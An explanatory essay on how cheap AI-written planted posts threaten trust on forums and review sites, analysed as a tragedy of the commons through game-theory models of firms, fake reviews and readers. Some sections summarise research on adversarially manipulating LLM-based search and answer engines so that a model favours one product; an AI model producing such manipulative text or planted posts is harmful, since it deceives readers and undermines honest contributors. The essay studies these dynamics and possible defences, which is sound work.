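# The Tragedy of the Commons in AI Persuasion and Engagement on Public Platforms

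## What is the shared resource, and who competes to use it?

A user-input site is a website whose users write most of its content, such as a forum, a review site, a question-and-answer site or a social network. People consult these sites because they expect the content to come from ordinary people with no stake in the matter. A firm can exploit that expectation with planted posts, which are posts, comments, reviews or votes that it arranges and presents as coming from independent people. Generative AI, which produces fluent text on demand, makes planted posts very cheap. Each firm may gain from planting them, but together the firms may destroy the trust that made the posts worth planting. Economists call this pattern a tragedy of the commons.

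Someone who wants headphones might type "best headphones reddit" into Google to find discussions on Reddit, a large network of forums run mostly by volunteers. According to the online publication Every, people search this way to avoid blogs that have learned to game the search rankings, and to hear from people instead of companies. In a reader poll by Android Authority, a site about phones, almost 70% of more than 2,400 voters said they add "reddit" to their searches at least sometimes. Their comments suggest they mostly want reviews and other opinions. The voters chose to take part and presumably like gadgets, so the figure is a poor guide to shoppers in general. Still, enough people rely on the trick that its failure made news. In June 2023, Reddit users were protesting the company's decision to charge for outside software's access to the site's conversations. *A popular Google search hack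 doesn’t work because of the Reddit protests* (Pastis, 2023) reported complaints that Google had become less effective.

A headphone buyer who reads a stranger's praise for a product on a hobby forum assumes that the stranger has nothing to sell, and infers that the praise probably comes from using it. Nobody certifies that assumption, and the inference holds only as long as most of these strangers have nothing to sell.

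### What planted posts use up

The oldest worry about online forums concerns attention. Kollock and Smith (1994), in *Managing the Virtual Commons*, studied Usenet, a system of roughly 4,500 discussion groups with no central authority. They named bandwidth as its key common resource, meaning both the machines' capacity to carry messages and the members' capacity to read them. In so large a system, a member can think, with some reason, that one more message makes no noticeable difference. When everyone thinks this way, the useful messages get lost among the rest. Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Virtues of Moderation*, a legal study of how online communities govern themselves, calls this outcome cacophony. Readers have to sort through the clutter, while the people who caused it keep the benefit.

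Each reader's attention belongs to that reader, but it behaves like a commons because anyone who posts can draw on it for free. Machine-written text adds to the demand. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) tentatively warns that generative tools could push a platform toward a collapse in quality if they multiply content while readers get no better at telling good from bad.

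Moderators, who remove unwanted posts and ban the people who write them, also have limited time. Each decision to flag, delete or hear an appeal is small, but Grimmelmann notes that they add up quickly. *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess* (Kingsbury, 2025) describes a small social-network server that asks newcomers to write a short application. For almost six years, this kept out all but a handful of spam accounts. Then plausible, personal applications written by a language model began to arrive. Kingsbury, a volunteer, had neither the time nor the emotional energy to screen them regularly, knowing that a mistake could let in a bot or shut a real person out of a community.

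Trust in unknown authors wears out more slowly than either and probably takes longer to come back. A reader who catches one planted review can't tell which of the others are fake, so suspicion falls on the honest ones too. A planted review that nobody catches does no such harm until the headphones disappoint. *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026) formalizes this, treating trust as a shared stock that credible material repairs and misinformation drains, and attention as a private budget that each person allocates. If misinformation drains trust faster than credible material repairs it, credible material takes people more effort to process, so they shift their attention toward misinformation and trust falls further. This loop is a result of the model, and how closely readers of product forums follow it is an empirical question. But it gives a reason to fear that a loss of trust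 could feed on itself rather than stay steady and proportionate.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's correction

The ecologist Garrett Hardin named the problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes a pasture open to all. Each herdsman keeps the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. The same argument applies to planted posts. The firm that plants a review gets the sale, while the loss of trust spreads across every other firm, every honest reviewer and every reader.

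Hardin accepted that an open pasture may work well for centuries, because war, poaching and disease keep the herds below what the land can carry. The tragedy begins when those checks disappear. On user-input sites the comparable check was labour, because somebody had to write each fake review, or at least copy and paste it. A site could therefore have survived for years with no real defence against planted posts, and its survival would be weak evidence of how it will fare once writing takes almost no effort.

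Hardin thought ruin was inevitable unless people accepted some form of mutual coercion. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, found that many groups had avoided it. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) describes how colleagues screened more than 500 case studies of shared resources for comparable records. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had worked out informal rules about who could fish where and how much they could take. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers managed themselves, 18 performed well. No particular rule explained success, but the lasting systems tended to have clear boundaries between users and outsiders, rules that the people affected could help change, monitoring by users or people answerable to them, and penalties that started low and rose for repeat offenders.

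Ostrom's group also studied the problem in the laboratory. Eight subjects each divided tokens between a market with a fixed return and a shared market whose return depended on how much everyone put in. Game theory predicted that self-interested players would put a total of 64 tokens into the shared market, although the group could earn considerably more by limiting the total to 36. The subjects put in even more than 64. Overuse fell when the experimenters let them talk face to face, even though their promises were not binding.

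Although Ostrom corrected Hardin, she found that his bleak prediction holds up fairly well where people don't know one another, can't communicate effectively and can't build up agreements and sanctions. Rival headphone makers planting reviews under false names look a lot like that case. They could in principle talk to each other through trade associations, but none of them can see what the others are planting.

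Kollock and Smith had already compared Usenet with Ostrom's list of features. Its boundaries were weak, because almost anyone could post almost anywhere. Its sanctions were weak too. When somebody spread a pyramid scheme across the groups under the heading "MAKE MONEY FAST", other members could do little more than warn, complain and insult. Monitoring was stronger, because every member could see every message, usually with the sender's e-mail address attached, which made misbehaviour easy to spot. Planted posts remove this advantage, because hardly anyone who sees one can tell that it breaks a rule.

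Unlike Usenet, Reddit has an owner. Ostrom distinguishes the nature of a resource from who owns it. A fishery or a forest may belong to a government, a company, a community or nobody. Only a resource that nobody owns is open access in the strict sense, like Hardin's pasture. Ostrom also divides ownership into the rights to enter, to harvest, to manage, to exclude others and to sell. On Reddit, different people hold different rights. Anyone may read, and anyone with an account may post in most places. Volunteer moderators set the rules of their own forums and can ban people from them. The company can ban anyone from the whole site, change the terms or sell the business.

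Grimmelmann calls such an arrangement a semicommons, private property at one level and a commons at another. Having an owner who can exclude is a large advantage that Hardin's herdsmen lacked, provided that excluding planted posts serves the owner's interests. But a community, unlike a pasture, needs people to contribute as well as to hold back. The obvious way to protect it is to limit access, which discourages the honest contributors who make it useful.

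### Who competes, and for what

Brands want to reach buyers who add "reddit" to a search because these buyers are close to a purchase and have tuned out advertising. Levoy's *How Consumers Use Reddit for Product Research*, a marketing agency's pitch, tells brands that these people are looking for truth, not ads, and its title continues "your brand should be there". Brands can take part under their own names, but they are tempted to pose as ordinary users.

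Agencies like Levoy's want fees, and they need results to show clients. Sellers of accounts and votes supply the disguise, which may be an account with some history or enough upvotes to lift a comment to the top of a thread. These sellers have little reason to care whether the customer is a headphone maker, a crypto scam or a government. Vice's *Reddit Moderators Brace for a ChatGPT Spam Apocalypse* (2023) described how this trade affected moderators. Fake accounts that promoted products were already a large problem, but moderators could often recognise them because the same text recurred under different names. ChatGPT could write a new text for each account. A moderator of r/Technology, a forum with over 14 million subscribers, complained that Reddit's automatic filters usually caught a bot only after it had served its purpose.

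Engagement farmers publish in bulk to collect views, followers or votes that they can turn into money. They don't need to care what anyone believes. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes quotes a leaked report on the troll farms behind many large Facebook pages. According to the report, most of the people running them had financial motives and posted whatever drew the most engagement. Barnes flagged the leak as slightly dubious, so it is weak evidence of how common engagement farmers are, but it does illustrate how they operate.

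Political operators want to shift public opinion, or at least how it appears. Barnes cites estimates that paid party workers write about 0.5% of Chinese social media posts. Commercial astroturfing, the organised imitation of spontaneous public support, uses the same technique, and political and commercial campaigns compete for the same readers.

AI developers take something different from the commons. They train models on forum discussions, and the models then answer questions that people used to bring to the forums. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) also compares this to the tragedy of the commons, because the developers are undermining a source they depend on. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) cites a finding that activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to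 similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not readily available. This is a problem of undersupply, in which people stop contributing, and it would exist even if no firm planted posts. But it makes planted posts more harmful, because there are fewer honest posts to dilute them. Developers' use of forum text also gives brands a second audience, since a planted comment may reach people through a chatbot's answer. Attempts to make this happen are called answer engine optimization.

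The platforms want users, advertising revenue and, in Reddit's case, payment for access to the conversations. They too make money from people's trust in what strangers post. GWI's *From search to research*, market research made with Reddit, presents the site as the place where shoppers get the honest advice that influencers and search engines fail to give them, a claim that an agency could also use to sell planted posts.

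### Persuasion and engagement

That list includes two different aims: persuasion, which changes what readers believe or buy, and engagement, which holds their attention. A page that reposts cute animals can get engagement without persuading anyone, while a single planted comment that forty people read can sell headphones. The two also deplete different parts of the commons, since engagement farming mostly uses up attention and moderators' time, while covert persuasion uses up trust. Engagement often serves persuasion, because an account that has gathered votes with harmless material looks more like a person when it later recommends a product.

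Barnes expected AI to suit both because each is a short task with plentiful feedback. The operator can tell from views, clicks or purchases within minutes or days whether the text worked, and machine learning does well with that kind of feedback.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) doubts that there is a clear line between honest persuasion and manipulation, since a case made entirely of true statements can still mislead by selection. This makes it hard to blame the damage on manipulation alone. Planted posts are somewhat easier to classify. Every word about the headphones may be accurate, but the post still deceives because readers gave it weight in the belief that a customer wrote it.

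### The early predictions

Forum users saw the problem coming soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, in 2020. That July, Sarris (2020) predicted in *Commentdämmerung* that comment sections on sites like Reddit would decline. He thought very average people read very average comments there all day, so a language model would not have to write very well to match those comments.

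*Autoregressive Propaganda*, a forum post from the GPT-3 period, began with OpenAI's list of forbidden uses, which included automatic posting on social media and misleading people into thinking a human had written the text. It predicted that people would use such models for everything on the list within a decade. It argued that an attacker could hurt a group that depends on Reddit by flooding the site with plausible rubbish, even if the text persuaded nobody. If Reddit leaves the rubbish up, it crowds out human conversation, and if Reddit tries to remove it, the site enters an arms race that the post expected it to lose. This is sabotage rather than a tragedy of the commons, because the attacker wants to ruin the site. Brands could produce the same flood without wanting that result. GPT-3 wrote the second half of the post, and one reader admitted to nodding along for a while before concluding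 that the text had no point of view.

Barnes was more cautious about the power of any single message, because political canvassing and propaganda seemed to have small effects and evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers. Barnes worried more about AI companions and assistants that people would talk to for months, and gave each a 30% chance of arriving well before AI capable of long-range planning, while calling the numbers "very made-up". Forums do appear in the pessimistic five-year scenario, which runs to the end of 2026. In it, bots have become very hard to tell from ordinary users, and a state can easily fake the majority view online. I think Barnes's doubts about short messages probably apply less to shopping than to politics, since choosing one pair of headphones over another doesn't require changing any convictions.

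The most confident reply came from LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, where users discussed how to defend forums against GPT-style spam. One user argued that voting would solve the problem, because readers would vote down bad machine comments and good ones would be welcome. Others were less sure. One pointed to borderline comments carrying links that raise a site's search ranking, and another pointed out that spam costs orders of magnitude more when a human has to write it. The user who defended voting had also made a large exception for product reviews. Readers can judge an argument from the text alone, but they can't do the same with a comment that says a pair of headphones lasted four years, and whoever planted the comment can also plant votes for it.

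## Why would a firm join in if every firm ends up worse off?

Suppose N firms sell headphones to the readers of one forum. A planted post earns the firm behind it an extra profit g and costs c to write and place. It also does damage D, the future profit that all the firms together lose because readers trust the forum a little less. If the damage falls evenly, the firm that posted bears only D/N of it, so the post pays whenever

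g > c + D/N

The firms as a group gain from a post only if g is greater than c + D. If g is below that limit but still high enough for one firm to profit, planting the post benefits that firm and harms the group.

Suppose g = $5, c = $0.50, D = $20 and N = 50. A firm that posts alone earns $5, pays 50 cents and bears 40 cents of the damage, which leaves it $4.10 ahead. The other 49 firms lose 40 cents each. If all 50 firms post once, each still earns $5 and pays 50 cents, but it bears 40 cents of damage from each of the 50 posts, or $20, and ends up $15.50 behind. They would all have done better by not posting. But a firm that abstains while the other 49 post loses even more, $19.60. Posting leaves each firm $4.10 better off than abstaining, whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, although all would do better if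 all cooperated.

With only four firms, each would bear $5 of the damage from its own post, so it would hold back out of self-interest. With 50 firms, none would post if a human writer charged $5 per post, because each post would cost the firm $5.40, including its $0.40 share of the damage.

The example is too simple in that it keeps g at $5 no matter how many firms post. Some of that $5 probably comes from rivals' sales, and that part cancels out when every firm posts.

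### Evidence from AI search

Researchers can't easily vary how many firms plant posts on a real forum, but they can run a similar test with answer engine optimization. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, rewrote product descriptions and web pages in nine ways and checked whether a language model then cited them earlier in its answers. Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area gave a statistically significant gain. Where a method worked, early adopters gained the most, and the average gain shrank towards zero as everyone adopted it.

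A firm that abstains also loses visibility. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five pages compete for space in each answer. An untouched page scored about 20 for visibility when no rival had optimised, and about 18 on average across adoption levels from zero to 80%. At 80% adoption, even pages that used a single rewriting technique scored lower than pages did when nobody had optimised, because some rivals used stronger methods.

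These two experiments involve firms openly editing their own pages, and one page's gain is largely another's loss. They support the claim that firms feel pressure to join, but they don't show the whole market shrinking. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), by Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, comes closer to showing this. It tested text written to make a model prefer one product or plugin over its competitors. Each attacker could gain alone, but when several attacked at once, they harmed one another and lost traffic overall. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of this research, cautions that such experiments don't establish what equilibrium the real web would reach.

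### Why repetition might help

Headphone makers who compete this month will compete again next month. A firm might therefore leave a forum alone today if planting posts would provoke its rivals into doing the same for years. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models this possibility for AI search, where a language model reads web pages and ranks the products they describe. Two identical firms share a market worth 1 per period. In each period, each firm either leaves the ranking alone or tries to manipulate it. Four numbers determine the result:

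- p is the success rate, the probability that an attempt at manipulation works.
- c is the cost of an attempt, as a fraction of the whole market's value in one period.
- β is the degradation factor, the fraction of the market's value that survives when both attempts succeed and spoil the answers.
- δ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a firm values the next period's profit relative to this period's.

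On a forum, p would be the chance that a planted comment rises to the top of a thread and readers believe it. β would be what the forum is still worth to sellers once two of them have filled it with praise for themselves.

If only one firm succeeds, it takes the whole market. Otherwise the two firms split it. The table shows the four resulting payoffs for p = 0.8 and β = 0.4.

| What the firm and its rival do | Firm's payoff | With c = 0.1 | With c = 0.01 |
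|---|---|---|---|
| Only the firm manipulates (T) | (1 + p)/2 − c | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Neither manipulates (R) | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both manipulate (Q) | 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Only the rival manipulates (S) | (1 − p)/2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In a single round this is a prisoner's dilemma, since T > R > Q > S. Repetition changes the calculation if each firm threatens to punish the other. Hu starts with the harshest threat, which game theorists call the grim trigger: a firm holds back until its rival manipulates once, and then manipulates forever. A firm that always holds back earns R in every period, worth R/(1 − δ) in today's terms. A firm that breaks ranks earns T once and Q ever after. Restraint is at least as good if

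R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δQ/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − Q). Putting in the payoffs gives the lowest discount factor at which restraint can last:

δ* = (p − 2c)/(p + (1 − β)p²)

With p = 0.8 and β = 0.4, the denominator is 1.184. If an attempt costs 0.1, the threshold is 0.6/1.184, or about 0.51. If the cost falls to 0.01, the threshold rises to 0.78/1.184, or about 0.66, so firms must be more patient to hold back. A firm that values next period's dollar at 60 cents would hold back in the first case and manipulate in the second.

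These inputs are plausible for AI search. Hu estimates from published attacks that success rates are roughly 0.80 to 0.95 in some settings, and that costs range from 0.00015 to 0.45 of a period's market value. But when the manipulative text was on an external page, the success rate was at most about 25%. A planted forum comment is probably closer to that case. With p = 0.25 and c = 0.01, the threshold is 0.80.

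An established company should easily meet even a threshold of 0.80. If a period is a year, a firm that discounts future profits at 10% a year has a discount factor of about 0.91. If rivals can respond within a month, its discount factor per period is over 0.99. With p = 0.8 and β = 0.4, making manipulation free would raise the threshold only to 0.68. Taken at face value, the grim-trigger version of the model is therefore rather optimistic, since it implies that two ordinary companies that could watch each other would leave the ranking alone, however cheap language models became.

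This optimism depends largely on the severity of the threat. Few marketing departments would ruin a market forever because a competitor cheated once. Hu also works through tit-for-tat, in which the rival retaliates once and then holds back again. The threshold becomes 1 − 2c/p, which is 0.75 when the cost is 0.1 and 0.975 when it is 0.01. A firm that cheats takes sales from its rival in one period and loses about the same amount in the next, so apart from the cost of the attempt, the gain and the loss differ only in timing. With this milder threat, making manipulation nearly free does remove nearly all the room for restraint.

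If a firm pays 0.1 once, for software it can use forever, instead of paying it in every period, the grim-trigger threshold rises from 0.51 to 0.61. The threshold rises because firms no longer have to keep paying during a long war, which makes the war less damaging to them.

### When a partial defence backfires

Hu finds that manipulation can become more tempting when a search engine or forum reduces its success rate, p, by filtering out manipulative text or deleting planted posts. Let δ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and c = 0.05, and suppose a new filter cuts p from 0.8 to 0.6. Counting all future periods, the first firm to manipulate would have lost 0.013 of a period's market value before the filter, but gains the same amount after it. This is because the threshold has moved from 0.59 to 0.61, just above the firms' discount factor of 0.6.

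This happens because the filter reduces the punishment for breaking ranks, a future in which everybody manipulates, by more than it reduces the immediate gain. The gain is proportional to p, so it falls by a quarter. But the market spoils only when both firms' attempts succeed, and the probability of that is p², which falls from 0.64 to 0.36, or by 44%.

At this discount factor, the temptation to break ranks is greatest when the success rate p is about 0.56. The filter would have to push p below about 0.31 to make breaking ranks less tempting than it was at 0.8. But at a cost of 0.1 the firms would hold back with or without the filter, and at a cost of 0.01 they would manipulate either way. The filter makes them switch from restraint to manipulation only in a narrow range of costs around 0.05.

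The result also matters only where firms currently hold back for fear of spoiling the market. If both firms already manipulate, then at a cost of 0.01 the same filter raises each one's payoff per period from 0.30 to 0.38. The usual argument for deleting planted posts therefore still holds on a forum already full of them.

Hu draws a stronger conclusion about attackers who can choose their success rate, p. Capping p at, say, 0.7 would be futile, because firms could still choose the most profitable level, 0.56. This assumes that both firms have the same p, so a firm that chooses a weaker attack for itself also faces a weaker attack from its rival. A firm that could set only its own success rate, at a constant cost, would always want it as high as possible, so the cap would constrain it.

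I think a third finding is more useful for forums. If the cost of an attempt falls along with its chance of success, and is low enough to begin with, weak attempts are still profitable. Driving p close to zero wouldn't stop a firm that can plant a thousand comments for almost nothing and needs only a few to work. Hu therefore recommends making manipulation more expensive and punishing it, as well as making it less likely to succeed.

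### Unequal firms and larger groups

Real sellers differ in skill, budget and patience. In Hu's model, restraint lasts only if the firm most tempted to abandon it accepts it. That may be the firm with the better technique, the lower cost or the shorter time horizon. On a forum, it could easily be a seller that has no brand to protect and expects to trade under another name next year.

If one firm is skilled enough relative to its rival, it ends up better off when both manipulate than when both hold back. Suppose its attempts succeed 80% of the time and its rival's only 40%, with β = 0.4 and c = 0.01. When both manipulate, the stronger firm earns 0.59 per period, more than the 0.50 it would get from mutual restraint, while the weaker firm's payoff falls to 0.19. The formula for unequal firms gives the stronger firm a threshold discount factor of about 1.3. No discount factor can exceed 1,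 so the weaker firm's threats can't make it hold back, however patient it is.

Hu reports that with more than two firms, the threshold falls and restraint gets easier as the number of simultaneous attackers grows, because the attackers must share the winnings and each has less to gain. But this compares restraint with joining a large group that defects together. The usual test of whether cooperation is stable is whether one firm would defect while all the others hold back, and that firm would keep all the winnings.

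The general formula also wrongly gives every firm a winner's share when only some attempts succeed, including the firms whose attempts failed. With two firms, the amount for a sole winner is therefore twice that in the original two-firm model. Correcting this error and letting one firm defect alone reverses the result. With p = 0.8, β = 0.4 and c = 0.01, the threshold is 0.66 for two firms, 0.82 for three and 0.98 for ten. It rises because one of ten equal firms risks only a tenth of the market and could win most of it.

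Part of that increase comes from assuming that the market degrades only if all ten attempts succeed, which rarely happens. But even if the market became worthless as soon as all ten firms tried, the threshold would be 0.87. The assumption that one successful attempt captures the entire market matters more, since a planted comment about headphones wins only some of the sales. A smaller prize would make restraint easier and bring the model closer to the 50-firm example, where the prize was only $5 and every firm still posted because no firm threatened to retaliate.

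Laboratory experiments suggest that group size affects cooperation even when cooperation is theoretically possible. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021), people played a repeated dilemma for money. In each round, a player earned $20 if everyone cooperated, $29 for defecting while everyone else cooperated, $11 for defecting when someone else did too, and $2 for cooperating when someone else defected. After every round there was a 75% chance of another. With these payoffs, a grim trigger, in which players cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever, could in principle sustain cooperation in a group of any size if the chance of another round was at least 50%. Yet groups of four cooperated significantly less than pairs with the same payoffs, both in the first round and in later ones.

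Vespa and colleagues tested whether players fail to cooperate because they doubt that the others will. With these payoffs, cooperating is worth the risk only if a player thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that all the others will cooperate too. In a pair, that is a 33% chance for the one other player. If players choose independently, each of the other three in a group of four would need about a 69% chance of cooperating, and each of a firm's 49 rivals in a group of 50 would need about a 98% chance. In a version of the game where cooperation after the first round had been below 1%, letting players exchange free-form messages beforehand raised it to 80%. Talking also helped in Ostrom's experiments, but these results don't establish whether rival firms could reach and keep a real agreement.

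### A market that doesn't stay the same size

Hu assumes that total demand is the same in every period. Manipulation moves sales from one firm to another, and the market loses value only in periods when both firms' attempts succeed. If the firms stopped, the market would recover at once. Trust in a forum probably recovers more slowly, so today's planted posts would also hurt next year's sales.

Lasting damage gives a large, long-lived firm more reason to hold back, since it would keep suffering from the harm its own posts caused. But a firm that expects the forum to decline anyway has less future value to protect. If it values next year's dollar at 90 cents and expects the forum to lose 30% of its value each year whatever it does, it behaves as if its discount factor were 0.63, which is below the two-firm threshold of 0.66. A belief that planted posts will ruin the forum could therefore encourage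 firms to plant their own early.

The model also leaves out how readers and the platform would react. As planted posts multiply, readers may discount what they read, which would change both p and β. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) makes the platform a player, but gives it only partial information. Suppliers see its defences before deciding how to rewrite their pages, while the platform sees only the pages before and after the change.

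### Hidden posts and disposable names

The grim trigger works only if firms can tell when a rival has cheated. Hu assumes that each firm sees what its rival did at the end of every period, and acknowledges that this is the best case for cooperation. Real firms see rankings, traffic and sales instead. If a headphone maker's sales drop in March, its rival may have planted posts or made better headphones. The firm could retaliate after every bad month and risk punishing a rival that hadn't cheated, or wait for proof and let a rival cheat unpunished.

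Economists studied the same difficulty in cartels long before AI search. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that a cartel could in principle police itself even when demand is uncertain, though its members would go through occasional price wars even when nobody had cheated. People in experiments don't seem to manage this. In *Collusion with secret price cuts*, groups with imperfect information colluded less than groups with full information, and they tended to settle on the outcome expected if the game were played only once instead of using trigger strategies.

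The problem gets worse in large groups, because one firm's behaviour disappears into the total. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, put a limit on what the threat of future punishment can achieve. They measure how much one player's action can change the probability of any public signal, using two small numbers, ε and γ. The measure comes from research on privacy, where it describes how little a published statistic reveals about any one person. If payoffs in each period run from 0 to 1, then in equilibrium no player can be giving up more than

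δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ)

by not taking the most profitable action in the current period. Let δ = 0.9 and let ε and γ add up to 0.001, because one firm's planted posts barely change how trustworthy a forum looks. The limit is then 0.009. Fear of the future could stop a firm from planting posts only if they would earn it less than 1% of the largest possible payoff. Extreme patience loosens the limit, but the more firms there are, the less each one tends to affect the signal.

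Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, similarly find that cooperation is impossible when the information that monitoring provides per player is much smaller than the rate at which players discount the future. This also points to a remedy, which is to gather information about individual firms rather than the general state of the forum. An earlier version, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), showed that random audits, in which every player has the same chance of being inspected in each period, can support cooperation if they yield enough information for the size of the group. Headphone makers cannot audit one another's accounts, but a platform at least has the records.

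Anonymity makes cooperation harder even when everyone can see what happens. Some accounts will plant posts whatever anyone else does, because a scammer runs them or their owner doesn't expect to be around for long. A rule that punishes everybody after the first planted post would therefore collapse almost immediately, while one that tolerates a few lets every other firm plant posts and pass as one of those accounts. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove that under fairly general conditions this uncertainty makes cooperation impossible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between anonymous, randomly matched players.

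Punishing individual accounts avoids that problem only if the firm can't escape the punishment, and on most forums a firm whose account is banned can open another. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that a community can still sustain a good deal of cooperation if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that they accept poor treatment until they have built a reputation. A firm that starts again under a new name then has to go through that treatment again. But so do honest newcomers, such as the person who joins a forum to report that a pair of headphones broke after a month. And the poor treatment deters a firm only if it outweighs what the firm's planted posts will earn, which is hard to ensure when the firm can buy an account that already has a reputation.

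## Do readers discount the manipulation, and who loses if they do?

Readers who know that firms plant praise can discount it. Suppose the average pair of headphones deserves 3.5 stars and its maker adds half a star with planted reviews. A reader who sees 4 stars takes off half a star and arrives at 3.5, so the firms have paid for reviews that fooled nobody. Yet no firm can safely stop, because readers would still take half a star off its honest rating.

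Dellarocas (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, called this a "rat race". The rating equation that Yasui and Yoshimoto (2025), in *Oligopoly Competition in Fake Reviews*, share with Dellarocas makes it possible to put a number on the penalty for honesty:

R = θ + F + ε

Here R is the product's rating, θ is its true quality, F is the inflation from planted reviews, and ε is luck, meaning that honest reviewers happen to be generous or harsh. Readers see only R. If they know the average quality μ and expect an average inflation of F̄, their best estimate of the quality is

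μ + λ(R − μ − F̄)

where λ is the weight they give the rating, which is lower when honest reviews are noisy. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of half a star, luck has a standard deviation of a quarter of a star, and all firms inflate equally. Then λ is 0.8. An average pair with the usual half star of inflation shows 4.0, and readers correctly put it at 3.5. Without planted reviews it shows 3.5, and readers put it at 3.1.

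Dellarocas proved that in a broad class of settings, when honest opinions are precise enough, society and firms of every quality would be better off if nobody could manipulate the forum. In this example the firms lose money but the ratings remain as informative as before, unlike in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, where planted posts wore down trust.

### When manipulation helps readers

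So far every firm has inflated its rating by the same amount. If better firms inflate more, the ratings spread out. Suppose inflation is F = αθ + γ, where θ is the firm's quality, α measures how strongly inflation rises with quality, and γ is the same for every firm. If α is 0.5, two pairs of headphones that truly differ by one star will have ratings one and a half stars apart, while the random variation in honest reviews stays the same. Readers who understand this can more easily tell good headphones from bad ones.

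The share of the variation in quality that such readers can recover from the ratings is

(1 + α)² / ((1 + α)² + s²)

where s is the standard deviation of luck divided by that of quality, here one half. Equal inflation (α = 0) gives 80%, the same as no inflation at all. If α is 0.5, the share rises to 90%. If worse firms inflate more and α is −0.5, it falls to 50%.

Dellarocas found that better firms manipulate more than worse ones when they gain more, net of cost, from a little extra manipulation. Yasui and Yoshimoto show how ordinary competition can give better firms this larger gain. A better reputation lets a firm sell more headphones and charge more for each pair, so its profit grows with roughly the square of its advantage. Raising an advantage from 1 to 2 adds 3 units of profit, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds 7. The firm with good headphones therefore has more reason to plant reviews.

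Yasui and Yoshimoto find that when several firms compete and readers discount correctly, planted reviews leave average prices and sales unchanged. Readers gain a little because they match their purchases to quality more closely, and firms lose what they spend on planting. A firm's best level of planting doesn't depend on how much its rivals plant, since readers already allow for the rivals' inflation. If a regulator made planting very expensive for one headphone maker, the others would plant as much as before.

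This good result for readers holds only if they know how much firms of each quality inflate their ratings and what planting reviews costs each firm. The equation also sets no upper limit on ratings, whereas most review sites stop at five stars, so a firm with excellent headphones may have little room to stand out.

### When the worse product gets more promotion

In August 1999, posts recommending a new singer, Christina Aguilera, began to appear on Britney Spears message boards. Employees of a promotional firm, Electric Artists, wrote many of them in the style of fans. *Promotional Chat on the Internet* (Mayzlin, 2006) uses the case to introduce a model in which firms plant more praise for worse products.

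Two firms sell competing products at the same price. The firms and some early buyers know which is better, but an uninformed buyer doesn't. The early buyers post honest praise for the better product, while each firm posts anonymous praise for its own. The uninformed buyer reads one message picked at random and decides whether to follow it, knowing that a firm may have written it.

Suppose there are 30 honest posts, a sale is worth $400, and planting N posts costs N²/2 dollars, so each further post costs more than the last. Mayzlin's formulas then give 2 planted posts from the firm with the better product and 8 from the firm with the worse one. Of the 40 posts, 32 praise the better product, so a buyer who follows one post picked at random chooses the better product 80% of the time. Online talk stays persuasive even though the firm with the worse product does most of the planting.

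The better firm plants fewer posts because it already has 30 that it didn't have to plant. One more post would raise its chance of a sale by about half a percentage point, compared with two points for its rival. A good reputation makes further praise less necessary in Mayzlin's model, rather than more valuable as in the model Yasui and Yoshimoto use. Mayzlin's firms also compete for a different prize, one sale at a fixed price, so the better firm can't use its reputation to charge more.

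The two accounts therefore disagree about who loses. Without planted posts, the better firm in the example would always make the sale. Planted posts lower its expected profit from $400 to $318 and raise the worse firm's from $0 to $48, so the worse firm has no reason to want the race to stop.

Someone who reads a few comments in a thread about headphones is closer to Mayzlin's buyer than to someone studying an average of 2,000 ratings. But where votes or search rankings send most buyers to whatever comes top, a small lead can be very valuable, which favours the view that better firms gain more. Both patterns could also occur at once. Yasui and Yoshimoto note that a firm may plant more when its product turns out well, even though firms with weaker reputations plant more on average, perhaps because they have less to lose if exposed. *Controlling Fake Reviews* (Yasui, 2023) similarly finds that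 a given seller fakes more when its quality is higher and less when its reputation is better, so an unknown maker of good headphones would be the most tempted.

### Readers who take ratings at face value

If readers don't know that the average pair's 4-star rating includes half a star of planted praise, they estimate the pair's quality at 3.9 instead of 3.5. Yasui and Yoshimoto worked out what happens when all readers are this naive. In their numerical examples, firms plant more praise than they would for sceptical readers, and readers end up worse off than with no planting. Firms lose profit when planting gets more expensive, because they can't exploit readers as much. With sceptical readers, firms gain profit when planting gets more expensive.

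Buyers' naivety also changes how firms respond to each other. When one firm inflates its rating with planted reviews, it draws naive buyers away from its rival. The rival then has fewer sales to gain by planting reviews of its own, so it plants fewer.

When a site makes honest reviews more accurate, for example by leaving out inexperienced reviewers, readers rely more on the rating, which makes inflating it more profitable. In the numerical examples, naive readers end up worse off as a result, while readers who adjust for the inflation gain slightly.

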